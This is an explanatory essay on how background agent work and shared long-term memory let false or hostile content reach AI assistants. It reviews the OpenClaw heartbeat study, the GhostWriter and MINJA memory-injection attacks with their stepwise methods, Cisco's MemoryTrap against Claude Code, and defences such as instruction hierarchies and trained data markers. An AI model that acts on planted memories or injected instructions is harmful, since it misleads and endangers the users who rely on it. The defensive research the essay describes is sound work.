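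The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google reports only this relative increase, so its significance is hard to judge. The company expects attacks to become more frequent and sophisticated as agents become more valuable targets and AI makes attacks cheaper to run. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that the security company Forcepoint published its own evidence of such attacks in the same week.

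Google's method would miss an injection with unusual wording, like the EchoLeak email, which never mentioned AI. It also counts attempts without measuring whether any assistant obeyed them. The archive leaves out most social media and everything behind a login, including private email, so it can't be used to estimate how many messages like the stranger's reach real inboxes.

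## How does background work influence a later conversation in the same session?

The email about version 2.4, unlike the stranger's email, can do harm even if the model follows no instruction. The assistant read it during a scheduled check while the owner was away from her desk, so she may not know it exists.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) begin *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* with nearly the same case. An agent checks its user's email in the background and reads a message, apparently from a coworker, that recommends a particular version of some software. Days later the user asks the agent to deploy the software, and it picks that version. They measured how often false claims influence an agent's later actions this way in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent used through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Slack.

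### The heartbeat

OpenClaw calls the model at regular intervals even when nobody has written to it, by default every 30 minutes. This is the heartbeat. Its purpose, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026), is to let the model raise anything that needs attention without spamming the user. In the version that Zhang and colleagues tested, it worked like this:

1. The scheduler adds a fixed prompt to the main session, where the owner also chats. The prompt tells the agent to follow a file of background tasks strictly and not to repeat old tasks from earlier chats.
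2. The model receives the prompt as an ordinary user message, after the conversation so far. It may then call tools to read email, news feeds, code repositories or social sites, and the harness adds the results to the session.
3. If nothing needs attention, the model replies HEARTBEAT_OK. OpenClaw recognises this reply and doesn't deliver it.

The owner's chat window shows only the alerts. It leaves out the heartbeat prompt, the tool calls and their results, but the model may receive all of them again with her next message. Even after a night with no alerts, the model's input may include a night's worth of email that doesn't appear in her chat window.

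Giving these prompts the user role also caused a bug in OpenClaw itself. Before compaction, the harness checked only the roles to decide whether a session contained real conversation worth summarising, so it counted empty heartbeat turns as conversation. According to OpenClaw's *fix(compaction): skip compaction only when session has no meaningful conversation*, sessions grew past 200,000 tokens and the agent stopped responding.

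Heartbeats can change a session's settings as well as its text. An owner may choose a smaller, cheaper model for heartbeats, and OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* warns that this model can remain in use for the next message. If the chat's history is too long for the smaller model, that message fails.

### From exposure to memory to behaviour

Zhang and colleagues trace a false claim through exposure, memory and behaviour. Exposure happens when a heartbeat reads outside content. Memory is whatever keeps that content available afterwards. At first this is just the session, but OpenClaw also has long-term memory, chiefly a file called MEMORY.md, which it loads into the system prompt when a new session starts. Behaviour is the later answer or action that relies on the content.

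Content from the session can get into MEMORY.md when the user asks the agent to save what it has learned, or when the agent writes a note unasked. In some configurations, OpenClaw also prompts the model to store lasting memories just before compaction.

The claim can lose its source, which Zhang and colleagues call source laundering. When a user asks an agent to look something up, the answer will probably include a reference that the user can judge. During a heartbeat, no user is there to judge it. For example, the claim about version 2.4 might reach the inbox assistant at nine on Tuesday, in a tool result that also shows the sender's address. That evening the owner asks the assistant to save anything important, and it writes "Deploy version 2.4" in its notes. On Wednesday, a new session loads the note together with things the owner actually told the assistant. Without anyone checking it,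 the claim has moved from the lowest rank in OpenAI's ranking of roles, tool output, to the highest, the system prompt.

This part of the argument is based on OpenClaw's design. Zhang and colleagues counted how often the agent saved a false claim, but they didn't report whether its notes included the claim's source.

### Nine false posts

A heartbeat can pick up a false claim from any outside source it reads. Zhang and colleagues chose a social site for their experiment because one post there can reach many agents, and few users read what their agents read. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in January 2026. The researchers built a private replica from its open-source code to avoid exposing other people's agents to false posts. They reset the site between runs and gave each run a fresh community.

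They wrote nine false posts, three in each of three domains:

- **Software.** Each post recommends a version of a real package that has a known security flaw. One praises version 3.2.1 of passport-saml, a login library, although an attacker can get around its signature check. Version 3.2.2 is safe.
- **Finance.** Each post compares two invented cryptocurrency services and recommends the one with a hidden weakness.
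- **Academic references.** Each post praises a paper that doesn't exist, complete with authors, venue and identifier.

After the assistant had read a post during a heartbeat, the user asked a related question, such as which version of passport-saml the team should install. The assistant counted as misled if it cited the invented paper or recommended the flawed option without mentioning the risk.

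The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, in the OpenClaw version of 24 January 2026. The same model judged the answers, which is a weakness. But most verdicts depended on something concrete, such as whether the answer recommended 3.2.1, so there was less room for bias than in a judgement of quality. Zhang and colleagues also checked a sample by hand but don't report how often their verdicts matched the model's.

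OpenClaw users can describe their agent's character in a file. Zhang and colleagues wrote five such personas: Bold, Cheerful, Curious, Wise and Skeptical. The files include how the agent should treat information. Bold's typical reply to a warning is "Life's too short to play it safe!", while Skeptical asks for sources and doesn't accept a claim just because it is popular.

### In the same session

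In the first study, the user asked the question straight after the heartbeat, in the same session. Zhang and colleagues varied who had written the post (a moderator or an ordinary account) and whether the comments below it all agreed. Both affected how often the agents were misled, but agreement mattered more. The agents were misled much less often when at least one comment expressed doubt, even if a moderator had written the post. When all the comments agreed, even a post from an ordinary account misled many agents.

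An attacker who can't become a moderator can still easily open several accounts that agree with each other. An inbox doesn't usually show this kind of agreement because emails have no comments below them. Someone could send the claim about version 2.4 from several addresses, but a single email would probably persuade the assistant less often than the forum posts did.

With a moderator's post and unanimous comments, the agents were misled at these rates:

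| Persona | Without web search | With web search available |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bold | 61.1% | 61.1% |
| Cheerful | 58.3% | 52.8% |
| Curious | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Wise | 50.0% | 47.2% |
| Skeptical | 16.7% | 11.1% |

The highest rate, 61%, isn't typical because it comes from a persona whose instructions make light of warnings. The average across all five personas is 47%. A few sentences in the Skeptical file made a large difference, so scepticism would be an easy defence to add. But every post in question was false, so the experiment doesn't show whether the sceptical agent would also have rejected true and useful information.

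Web search hardly helped, lowering the average only to 44%. The agent could decide whether to search, and sometimes it didn't, or it searched and still followed the post. With search, the average fell from 38% to 27% for invented papers but rose from 48% to 55% for the financial questions, where Bold went from 67% to 92%. Judging by the percentages, each of Bold's two figures comes from only about a dozen runs, so the rise may be chance. Even so, a user who gives her assistant a search tool can't assume it will use it to check what it has read.

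### In a later session

For the second study, Zhang and colleagues kept the moderator's post and the unanimous comments. After the heartbeat, the user gave the agent unrelated tasks and then used one of four wordings to ask it to save its memories. A control group got no such request. The researchers checked whether the false claim had been saved, ended the session, and asked the question in a new one.

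| Request to save | Claim saved | Misled in the new session | Misled with web search available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint to jot down anything interesting | 26.7% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Polite request to save what it learned today | 40.0% | 24.4% | 11.1% |
| Direct instruction to save everything important | 64.4% | 42.2% | 22.2% |
| Explicit request to review the session and save useful findings to MEMORY.md | 91.1% | 75.6% | 42.2% |

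The first row is the experiment's control. In a new session without a saved note, the agent never chose the flawed option, so its mistakes in the other runs seem to come from the posts. The row also limits how far the results support the wording of the paper's title, that background execution "inherently enables" silent pollution of memory, because a false claim reached long-term memory only after the user had asked the agent to save something.

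All the percentages in the table are multiples of 1/45, which suggests 45 runs for each kind of request. Zero in 45 runs would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, and a heartbeat that runs 48 times a day gives even a rare event many chances to occur. In a long session, the prompt OpenClaw issues before compaction could also take the place of the user's request. Zhang and colleagues print this prompt but report no save rate for it.

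The user never asked the agent to save the post and didn't know about it. Requests like the first three are normal at the end of a working day. The fourth is more deliberate, because it names the file and asks for a review of the entire session. The 91% and 76% in Zhang and colleagues' summary would therefore apply to a careful user who regularly tidies up her assistant's memory. After a casual hint, fewer than one run in five ended with a misled answer.

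A saved claim may be more persuasive than the original post. In the same session, with the same posts and comments, the agents were misled in 47% of runs on average. After the explicit request, the rate in the new session was 76%, even though not every run had saved the claim. Source laundering could explain this, because a note in the agent's own memory file looks more reliable than a forum post. But the wording of the request may also have contributed, since asking for "useful findings" encourages the agent to present whatever it saves as useful. Separating these explanations would require comparing notes that name their source with notes that don't.

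Web search worked better here than in the same session. It reduced the rate after the explicit request from 73% to 20% for the financial questions, but only from 80% to 60% for software. Perhaps a short note is easier to overrule than a full discussion in which four people agree with the post, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test why.

### One false post among twenty

In the first two studies, the agent went straight to the false post during its heartbeat. The third study was closer to real use because the agent browsed a community of 20 posts, one of which was false, while new harmless posts kept arriving.

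The rates fell sharply. After the explicit request, the agent saved the false claim in 28.9% of runs and was misled in the new session in 17.8%, or 11.1% with web search available. After the casual hint, it saved the claim in 8.9% of runs and was misled in 4.4%, with or without search. The financial posts were still the most successful. After the explicit request, the agent saved 60% of them and gave a misled answer in a third of the runs.

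If this study also had 45 runs for each kind of request, 17.8% is eight runs, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 31%. Still, an attacker can publish on a busy site at almost no cost, and the false claim doesn't have to reach any particular agent. By contrast, perhaps only a few messages arrive in a person's inbox between two checks, so her assistant may give each one more attention than a post gets in a busy feed.

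Zhang and colleagues also present this study as a test of OpenClaw's context management, because the harness can prune old tool results. According to OpenClaw's *Session Pruning* (2026), the harness removes old tool results from the text it is about to send to the model, but leaves the stored history unchanged. It does this only if the session's last call to Anthropic's models was longer ago than a set time, now one hour by default. If the researchers ran the steps of a trial in quick succession, pruning may never have started. They write only that it "may" trim older results, so the 19 other posts alone could explain the lower rates. Pruning would also not remove any reply in which the assistant had already repeated the claim.

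### Is the shared session to blame?

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the shared session, but they did not run the same heartbeats in separate sessions to measure how much sharing contributes. They suggest four remedies, none of which they tested: isolating heartbeats in their own sessions, recording the source of each memory, making what heartbeats do more visible, and adding stronger checks before an agent uses background memories for sensitive tasks.

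The experiments also didn't include a condition in which the owner asks the agent to read the post, so we don't know whether a claim does more harm when it arrives in the background than during the chat. The difference may be small for the model, since in both cases the post is a tool result after a user message. But an owner who had asked for the post would know that the agent had read it and could doubt the answer.

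The missing comparison isn't a serious problem for answers within the same session, because the post can't change them if it stays out of the chat's context and nobody saves it. The runs without a save request support this, since the new session had neither the post nor a note about it, and no answer was misled.

Long-term memory is a weaker reason to separate heartbeats from conversation, because an isolated heartbeat, like a subagent, could still write the false claim to MEMORY.md. In the experiment, the agents had tools to edit files but saved none of the false claims unasked. But if the file of background tasks included "note any software updates", an isolated heartbeat might well save such a claim without the owner asking. A separate session prevents this only if the harness also restricts what the heartbeat can write.

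The size of the effect in today's assistants is also uncertain. OpenClaw lets users choose the model, and its example configuration uses Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model than Haiku 4.5. Larger models may be better at weighing a forum post against other evidence. The low rates that Anthropic and OpenAI report for prompt injection don't show how large the effect is, because those tests measure whether a model follows planted instructions, and these posts contain none.

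### What OpenClaw changed

On 16 February 2026, after the experiments, someone proposed a fix in OpenClaw's issue tracker for what its developers called "context window pollution from zero-information exchanges", meaning heartbeat turns in which nothing happened. The change, *fix(heartbeat): prune transcript for HEARTBEAT_OK turns*, makes the harness record the length of the session's transcript before each heartbeat. If the model then replies HEARTBEAT_OK, returns nothing or repeats an earlier alert, the harness cuts the transcript back to that length.

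This fix could help more than its description suggests. If the nine o'clock check reads the email about version 2.4 and finds nothing urgent, cutting back the transcript should remove the email along with the empty reply, so the claim would no longer be in the session at eleven. Zhang and colleagues accept that the fix reduces one form of pollution, but argue that the risk remains as long as heartbeats and chat share a session. They didn't repeat their experiment with the fix in place.

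The fix doesn't help when the heartbeat sends an alert. One of the fix's automated tests checks that the transcript keeps a turn with an alert. If the nine o'clock check warns the owner about a server failure, the owner sees only the warning, but everything else the check read stays in the session, including the email about version 2.4.

The second change came on 14 March 2026, when George Zhang, an OpenClaw developer who didn't co-write the study, added an option called isolatedSession. It runs each heartbeat in a new session with no conversation history. His commit message, in *Heartbeat* (Zhang, 2026), gives the reason as a reduction from about 100,000 tokens per heartbeat to between 2,000 and 5,000, and doesn't mention security. The figures are the project's own estimate, and the saving depends on the length of the chat history.

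In October 2026 the option is still off by default, and OpenClaw lists it as optional tuning with the same estimated saving. Unless the owner changes the setting, heartbeats run in the main session, and OpenClaw sends the prompt as a user message. The on-screen chat history hides heartbeat prompts and empty replies, but the stored transcript can contain them.

The current version also deliberately carries some results of silent background work into the chat. At the end of a heartbeat, the model can report a result and mark it as not worth a notification. OpenClaw then shows the owner nothing, but gives the model a short record of the result with her next message in that session. This is useful if, say, the assistant has noticed that a delivery is on its way and she later asks about it. But if the result is the false claim "The team has agreed on 2.4", the model receives that claim along with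 her question about which version to deploy.

Alerts have become easier to see. In July, OpenClaw didn't send heartbeat messages to any outside channel unless the user chose one. It now sends alerts to the owner's direct messages.

### Scheduled jobs

OpenClaw could run scheduled jobs separately before it added that option for heartbeats. These jobs, such as a report every morning at nine, run at exact times. According to OpenClaw's *Cron jobs (Gateway scheduler)* (2026), users could already choose in January between running a job in the main session and running it in isolation. George Zhang's change reused the code for isolated jobs.

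There are now four choices, which OpenClaw's *Automation payloads* describes:

| Where the work runs | Conversation history the model receives | Default for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main session | the owner's chat | heartbeats and reminders |
| Separate run tied to one conversation | a limited part of that conversation, from its end | jobs that the owner sets up in a chat |
| Isolated session | none | jobs set up without a chat, for example from the command line |
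| Named session | the job's own earlier runs | nothing |

The owner can also restrict the tools a scheduled job may use, for instance by withholding the one that sends mail. If she creates a job herself without setting a limit, it can use any tool.

Hermes, a personal agent from the AI company Nous Research, has the same division. The company's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a heartbeat as a normal user turn in the current conversation, with its full context, and says that each run of a scheduled job gets a fresh session.

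In August, OpenClaw's *Automation* recommended the heartbeat for checking an inbox every 30 minutes, because it can combine several checks and has the context of the chat. By October, OpenClaw advised users to set up inbox reviews as separate scheduled jobs. The same page still has a sample heartbeat checklist that begins with a scan for anything urgent in the inbox, so a user who copies it will run inbox checks in the shared session.

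If the owner follows the new advice and sets up the job in her chat, the emails stay in the job's own run, but its findings still have to reach her. OpenClaw's *How automations work* explains that the harness adds the final visible result to the conversation where she created the job, unless she has set another destination. If that result reads "The team has agreed on 2.4", the claim is back in her chat as a statement by the assistant, and the email that would show who made it is in another session.

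## Do separate chats stay separate when they share a memory?

A new chat starts with an empty history, but if the product has long-term memory, the context window may already contain notes from earlier chats. Even if the owner of the inbox assistant keeps the inbox checks in one chat and discusses her deployment in another, a note saved from the first could bring the claim about version 2.4 into the second.

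### How a memory gets into a new chat

ChatGPT's first memory feature, in 2024, gave the model a tool called "bio". Whatever the model wrote there appeared in later conversations, as Willison explained in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. The model usually used the tool only after a clear cue, such as being told to remember a trip to Singapore in July.

Since April 2025, ChatGPT has also inferred memories from chats. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that reads across many chats, combines what it learns, and revises the result over time. For example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. Some harnesses, including OpenClaw, can also ask the model for notes just before compaction.

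According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats and, depending on the plan and region, on files and content from connected apps such as Gmail. An email can therefore affect an answer even if the user has never discussed it with ChatGPT.

Products store memories as lists of notes, summaries, text files or database records. The simplest approach is to insert them all into the system prompt, ahead of the user's first message. A harness can also compare each new message with the stored records and insert only the most similar ones. Alternatively, the model can search the records itself. When Claude searches past chats, the search appears in the conversation as a tool call. Willison welcomed this in 2025 because he could see exactly when the model consulted his earlier chats. Memories found by search also have far less authority than those in the system prompt,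 because they normally arrive as tool output.

### A sign for Half Moon Bay

In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* (2025), Willison describes giving ChatGPT a photo of a dog on some gravel, shortly after the April 2025 update, and asking it to dress the dog in a pelican costume. The picture came back with a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the California town where he lives. When he asked about the sign, ChatGPT replied that it matched the setting and that he had mentioned being there before. A model's explanation of its own output isn't reliable, but ChatGPT's summary of his chats did include the town.

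The sign was easy to spot and remove, but a second case was worse. Willison was testing whether a model could identify where a photo was taken when he realised it could get his location from earlier chats, so he had to restart the experiment.

Willison admitted that the summary was well edited, but he objected to losing control of the context. He had been able to read and delete the old notes one by one, which he couldn't do with the new summary. OpenAI now offers a list of sources under some answers and a page that summarises what ChatGPT remembers, but it warns that both can be incomplete.

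### PersistBench

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect, called cross-domain leakage, in 18 models. It occurs when a memory from one part of the user's life inappropriately affects an answer about another, for instance when school experiences turn up in medical advice. Using such a memory doesn't count as leakage if it helps answer the question.

The benchmark has 500 samples, each with a question and between 4 and 16 memories in the system prompt. 200 samples test for leakage and include some memories from unrelated domains. Another 200 test for sycophancy, meaning agreement with a belief in the user's memories when the question calls for an objective answer. The remaining 100 questions can be answered well only by using a memory. A second model graded the answers. For leakage and sycophancy, each model answered three times and failed the sample if any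 answer was bad.

The median failure rate was 53% for leakage and about 97% for sycophancy, but the models differed a lot:

| Model | Leakage | Sycophancy | Useful memories missed or only partly used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 91% | 100% | 12% |

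These rates are probably much higher than those in everyday use. Pulipaka and colleagues generated the samples with a search that favoured combinations of memories and questions on which models failed. When they randomly swapped memories between samples, failures became 2 to 12 times rarer. Counting the worst of three answers also raises the figures. For a model that fails 53% of samples this way, the chance that any single answer leaks could be as low as 22%. The newest models in the test date from late 2025, and none of them used tools.

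Filtering the memories reduced leakage but increased failures on questions that needed a memory. In one experiment, the harness inserted only memories whose cosine similarity to the question exceeded a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.6 lowered the average leakage rate from 50% to 0%, but raised the failure rate on these questions from 20% to 97%. When a separate model chose the memories, leakage fell only to 31%, but failures on these questions rose less, from 19% to 27%.

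Neither filter would stop the false note "Deploy version 2.4", because it is on topic.

### Memories planted by email

An attacker can exploit shared memory by sending false information that will be relevant later. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tests such an attack, called GhostWriter, on office assistants that monitor an inbox and turn incoming messages into memories. In the paper's example, an email claims that a colleague has a new address. The assistant stores the address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, it sends the message to the attacker.

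The attacker can't access the memory or see what the user will ask, but they can word the email to resemble common requests, which makes the assistant more likely to retrieve it. Across five agent designs and four language models, the planted content got into memory in about 98% of attempts and took effect in about 60%.

The first figure mostly reflects how these agents work. Torres and colleagues note that agents with long-term memory tend to keep every interaction, whereas in the OpenClaw experiments the agent saved no false posts unless the user asked it to save something. An assistant that saves less gives the attacker fewer chances. Torres and colleagues propose stricter rules for what to save and a check on each memory when the agent retrieves it, and they report that this combination greatly reduced the attack's success with little loss of usefulness.

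### MINJA

If several people share one memory, an attacker can plant records just by using the assistant. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, call their version MINJA. One of their targets is a hospital agent that stores each question with its own reasoning and retrieves the most similar records as examples for new questions. Suppose the attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data:

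1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about patient A and adds that A's data is now saved under patient B. The agent reasons accordingly, and the harness stores the exchange.
2. The attacker asks similar questions with less and less of the addition. The agent retrieves its earlier reasoning as an example and repeats it.
3. In the end the question looks entirely normal, but the stored reasoning still leads from A to B. When a colleague asks about patient A, the agent retrieves these records and follows them.

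On average, 98.2% of the attacker's questions produced the intended reasoning, and 76.8% of the later questions from other users went wrong. The second figure ranged from 57% for one of the hospital databases to 99% for a shopping agent running on GPT-4o.

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) argues that these conditions were idealised, because a real hospital agent would already have many genuine records. When the agent started with six genuine records, two of them about the patient under attack, the success rate fell from 62% to 6.67% with GPT-4o-mini, and from 53% to 0% with Llama 3.1 8B.

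This is a strong effect from very few records, but Sunil and colleagues used only one pair of patients. They also planted only two questions per attack at first, whereas Dong and colleagues planted 15. Dong and colleagues also varied the number of harmless records. Increasing it from 25 to 100 cut the attack's success rate from 69% to 31% on one hospital database but hardly affected the other database or the shopping agent. Their harmless records had nothing to do with the patient under attack, so they competed less directly with the planted ones. By the same logic, a note of the owner's remark about version 2.3 would protect her better than a hundred notes about other things.

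MINJA also requires all users to share one memory, which a personal assistant normally doesn't have. Dong and colleagues reply that an attacker could take over someone's account. They also cite ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting as an example of shared memories. But OpenAI describes that setting as permission to use chats and memories to improve its models, which is different from using one user's memories in another user's chat.

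### MemoryTrap

Researchers at Cisco compromised the memory of Claude Code. One of them, Idan Habler, calls the flaw MemoryTrap in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*. In the version they examined, Claude Code kept notes in files called MEMORY.md and loaded the first 200 lines into the system prompt.

The attack began when a user asked Claude Code to set up a software project from an untrusted source. Claude offered to install the packages the project required, and the user agreed. One package contained a script that ran during installation, with the user's permissions. It overwrote the memory files of every project on the computer and changed a setting so that extra text entered the context before each prompt. If the user had turned automatic memory off, the script turned it back on at every launch.

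The planted notes presented insecure practices as project requirements. When the researchers then asked where to store a secret access key, Claude recommended putting it directly in the source code, where anyone with access to the code could read it, and gave no warning.

A script with these permissions can do plenty of damage without touching the memory, and Cisco acknowledges that this way of getting in is well known. But because the attack altered the memory, an assistant the user trusted kept giving bad advice in other projects and after a restart.

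Anthropic responded by taking user memories out of the system prompt in version 2.1.50. This gives the memories less authority, but a script can still change them. Anthropic told Cisco that it deliberately lets users, and scripts running as the user, modify settings and memories, and that users are responsible for checking the software they install.

### Confining memory

In his 2025 complaint Willison wrote, "What I want is memory within projects." OpenAI released that option three months later. A project in ChatGPT groups chats, files and instructions, and OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* explains that project-only memory works in both directions: chats in the project can't use outside memories or conversations, and outside chats can't refer to the project's. Temporary chats, and the incognito chats that Anthropic offers in Claude, confine memory for a single conversation:

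| Kind of chat | Can it use earlier memories? | Can it affect later chats? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, ordinary chat with memory on | yes | yes |
| ChatGPT, project-only memory | only context from the same project | only in the same project |
| ChatGPT, temporary chat, default setting | yes | no |
| ChatGPT, temporary chat, "Unpersonalized" | no | no |
| Claude, incognito chat | no | no |

Earlier chats can still affect a temporary chat on the default setting, so using one wouldn't have prevented the problem in Willison's photo test. A temporary chat doesn't affect later chats unless the user saves it, which makes it an ordinary chat that ChatGPT may use for memory.

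By default, ChatGPT projects aren't fully separate from other chats. On most plans, chats inside and outside a project can draw on each other. Enterprise and Edu plans keep those conversations apart, but chats in a project can still use saved memories. To keep a project separate, users have to choose project-only memory for it, and ChatGPT can't show them a list of what it remembers there. Shared projects always use project-only memory.

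Even a strict boundary between projects protects only the chats in other projects. If the owner handles her email and her deployment in the same project, the false claim can still reach her question. If she uses two projects, memory can't carry the false claim across, but it also can't carry a colleague's genuine warning that version 2.3 has a bug.

Removing a false memory takes several steps. In ChatGPT, deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it. OpenAI tells users to delete both and to remove the information from files and connected apps. The "Don't mention this again" option reduces later references but doesn't delete the source.

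### Labels, confirmation and expiry

A provenance label would show the owner that "Deploy version 2.4" came from an email. ChatGPT's list of sources partly does this, since it can include the chat, file or email that contributed to an answer. But the owner has to open the list, and it may be incomplete. Labels are harder to maintain when a background process merges many chats into one summary, because a single sentence may then have several sources. A label also shows only where a claim came from, so it might not warn the owner if the address in the GhostWriter example arrived in an email from a real colleague whose account the attacker had taken over.

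The harness could instead ask the owner to confirm each memory before saving it. She could then reject notes she knows are wrong, but with a check every half hour she might soon approve them without reading. It also matters who confirms, since the shopping agent in the MINJA experiments stored only exchanges that had satisfied the user, and the user was the attacker. In the Claude Code attack, the script wrote directly to the memory files, so it would have bypassed a confirmation step in the chat.

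Expiry limits how long a planted memory can do harm. Sunil and colleagues propose a version in which each memory has a trust score that falls with age, and the agent ignores memories below a threshold. They found the threshold hard to set, since a strict one rejected every entry and a lenient one missed subtle attacks. Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker can also plant a record just before the victim asks a question. Age is also a poor guide to whether a memory is true. The owner mentioned version 2.3 on Monday and the false email came on Tuesday, so her own remark would expire first.

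## Can a model be given separate channels for instructions and data?

When the harness builds the input on Tuesday, it has a record that the owner typed the remark about version 2.3 and that the mail tool returned the claim about 2.4. The model gets this distinction only as a few header tokens, whose meaning it has to learn in training. Some developers train the model to rank the existing roles. Others add dedicated markers, or change the network so that it represents the same word differently in an email than in an instruction.

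### Training a model to rank roles

In 2023, the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude 2.1 was just the text before the first "Human:", as Willison noted in *Claude*. Anthropic promised the model would follow this text more closely than anything after it.

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed an instruction hierarchy, which gives some parts of the input priority over others and puts plain data at the bottom. A developer can teach a model such a ranking by training it on conversations in which two texts conflict and rewarding the answer that follows the higher-ranked one. For example, if a user asks for a summary of a web page and the page contains an instruction to write a poem instead, the developer rewards the model for writing the summary.

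OpenAI's message-board test results suggest that models have become much better at this. But OpenAI also trains its models on generated attacks, so the ranking may not explain all of the improvement.

A ranking determines which instruction the model should follow when instructions conflict. The stranger's email doesn't conflict with anything, because the owner never told the assistant to keep the deployment notes private. The model must also be trained to treat everything in an email as data, not instructions.

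That stricter rule gets in the way of useful work. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, points out that agents often have to act on instructions they find in data, for instance when they learn to use a programming interface from its documentation. If the owner says "Do what Anna asks in her email", she wants the assistant to follow the email, so no fixed rank for emails is right in every case.

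### System messages in the middle of a conversation

During a session, a harness often has new information that the model should treat as reliable, such as a change to files on disk or a nearly exhausted token budget. It could add this to the system prompt at the start of the conversation, which would invalidate the cache, or send it as a user message, as OpenClaw does with its heartbeat prompts. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* describes another option, available on Claude Opus 4.8 and newer models, in which the harness adds a message with the system role at the point where the new information or rule starts to apply.

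Claude normally follows instructions in user messages too, so a message's role matters mainly when instructions conflict. A system message then takes precedence over a user message, and a later system message takes precedence over an earlier one, including the system prompt at the start. But Anthropic trains Claude to resist instructions that seem to work against the user, even when they are in a system message. So Anthropic advises developers to state what has changed instead of writing "ignore what the user said".

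Anthropic warns developers not to put tool output, retrieved documents or web text into a system message, because Claude would treat that text as coming from the developer. If the harness put the stranger's email there, the request for the deployment notes would outrank the owner's instructions. AWS's *Mid-conversation system messages*, which covers the same feature on Amazon's cloud service, says the interface rejects system messages that are in the wrong position or contain images or documents, but the developer decides what the text contains.

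A developer could break Anthropic's rule without noticing. Suppose the inbox check ends with the finding "The team has agreed on 2.4", and the harness puts this in a system message as the result of a background check. The system role now contains a claim from an email, even though the email itself was never placed there.

System messages can also remove a tool partway through a session and restore it later, though this feature is still in beta. The harness could remove the email-sending tool before each inbox check and restore it when the owner writes. The stranger's request would then fail at nine o'clock, but the email would still be in the session at eleven, when the model can send mail again.

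Another beta option makes a system message temporary. The model receives it only until the next user message or tool result arrives, so a reminder repeated throughout a long run doesn't pile up in the context.

On most models, developers can also use a system message to pass on something the user typed while the agent was still working. This may fail on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic trained to resist injections in tool results. They may mistake a system message right after a tool result for untrusted text and ignore it. Anthropic tells developers to put the user's words in a user message on these models. The failure suggests that a message's position, as well as its role label, affects how the model identifies its source.

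### Markers trained for the purpose

Models learn general-purpose role markers from all kinds of conversations. Chen and colleagues instead trained models specifically to keep instructions and data apart. Their StruQ (2024) puts the two into separately marked parts of the input and fine-tunes the model to ignore commands in the data part. Their SecAlign (2025) trains the model to prefer an answer that ignores an injected command over one that follows it. Both methods change the model's weights.

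Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LTBD*, leave the weights as they are and add four new tokens to the vocabulary. For an inbox check, the input would look like this, with the new tokens described in words:

> *(instruction begins)* Summarise today's emails. *(instruction ends) (data begins)* the text of the emails *(data ends)*

Training changes only the embeddings of these four tokens. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the network.

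Zhao and colleagues started from about 51,000 examples, each with an instruction and in many cases some data to apply it to. They left half of the examples unchanged and added injected commands to the data in the rest. For each attacked example, they recorded the original model's answer to the clean version, *y*⁺, and its answer to the attacked version, *y*⁻. Training then minimised

−log *p*(*y*⁺) − 0.3 · log σ(0.1 · [log *p*(*y*⁺) − log *p*(*y*⁻)]),

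where *p* is the probability of an answer given the marked input, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first term makes the clean answer more likely. The second adds a penalty that grows as the attacked answer becomes more likely relative to the clean one. On unchanged examples, only the first term applies.

Zhao and colleagues report these results for Llama 3 8B. The last column shows how often GPT-4o, acting as judge, chose the model's answers over GPT-4 Turbo's on ordinary tasks.

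| Defence | Attack success, AlpacaFarm | Attack success, SEP | Attack success, CyberSecEval 2 | Ordinary answers preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.3% | 74.5% | 45.5% | 33.8% |
| StruQ, all weights trained | 0% | 0.4% | 10.9% | 27.9% |
| SecAlign | 0% | 3.1% | 18.2% | 27.0% |
| Four trained markers | 0% | 2.0% | 7.3% | 35.7% |

The markers stopped about as many attacks as the older methods, without the loss of quality. One reason may be that the training target was the model's own normal answer. On three other models of similar size, no AlpacaFarm attack succeeded either, and between 2% and 13% of CyberSecEval 2 attacks did. Judging by the percentages, CyberSecEval 2 had only 55 cases and AlpacaFarm 208, so even with no successes on AlpacaFarm, the true rate there could still be a little over 1%. Ordinary ability fell most on Llama 3.1 8B, where the share of preferred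 answers in the SEP tasks dropped from 59% to 55%.

A control experiment shows that the position of the markers matters. Zhao and colleagues trained the same four tokens but put them all at the front of the input. On Llama 3.1 8B, 33.8% of the SEP attacks succeeded, compared with 3.4% when the tokens stood at the boundaries. Neither version used the second term of the formula. So the model uses the markers to tell instructions from data, rather than just responding to them as a general warning.

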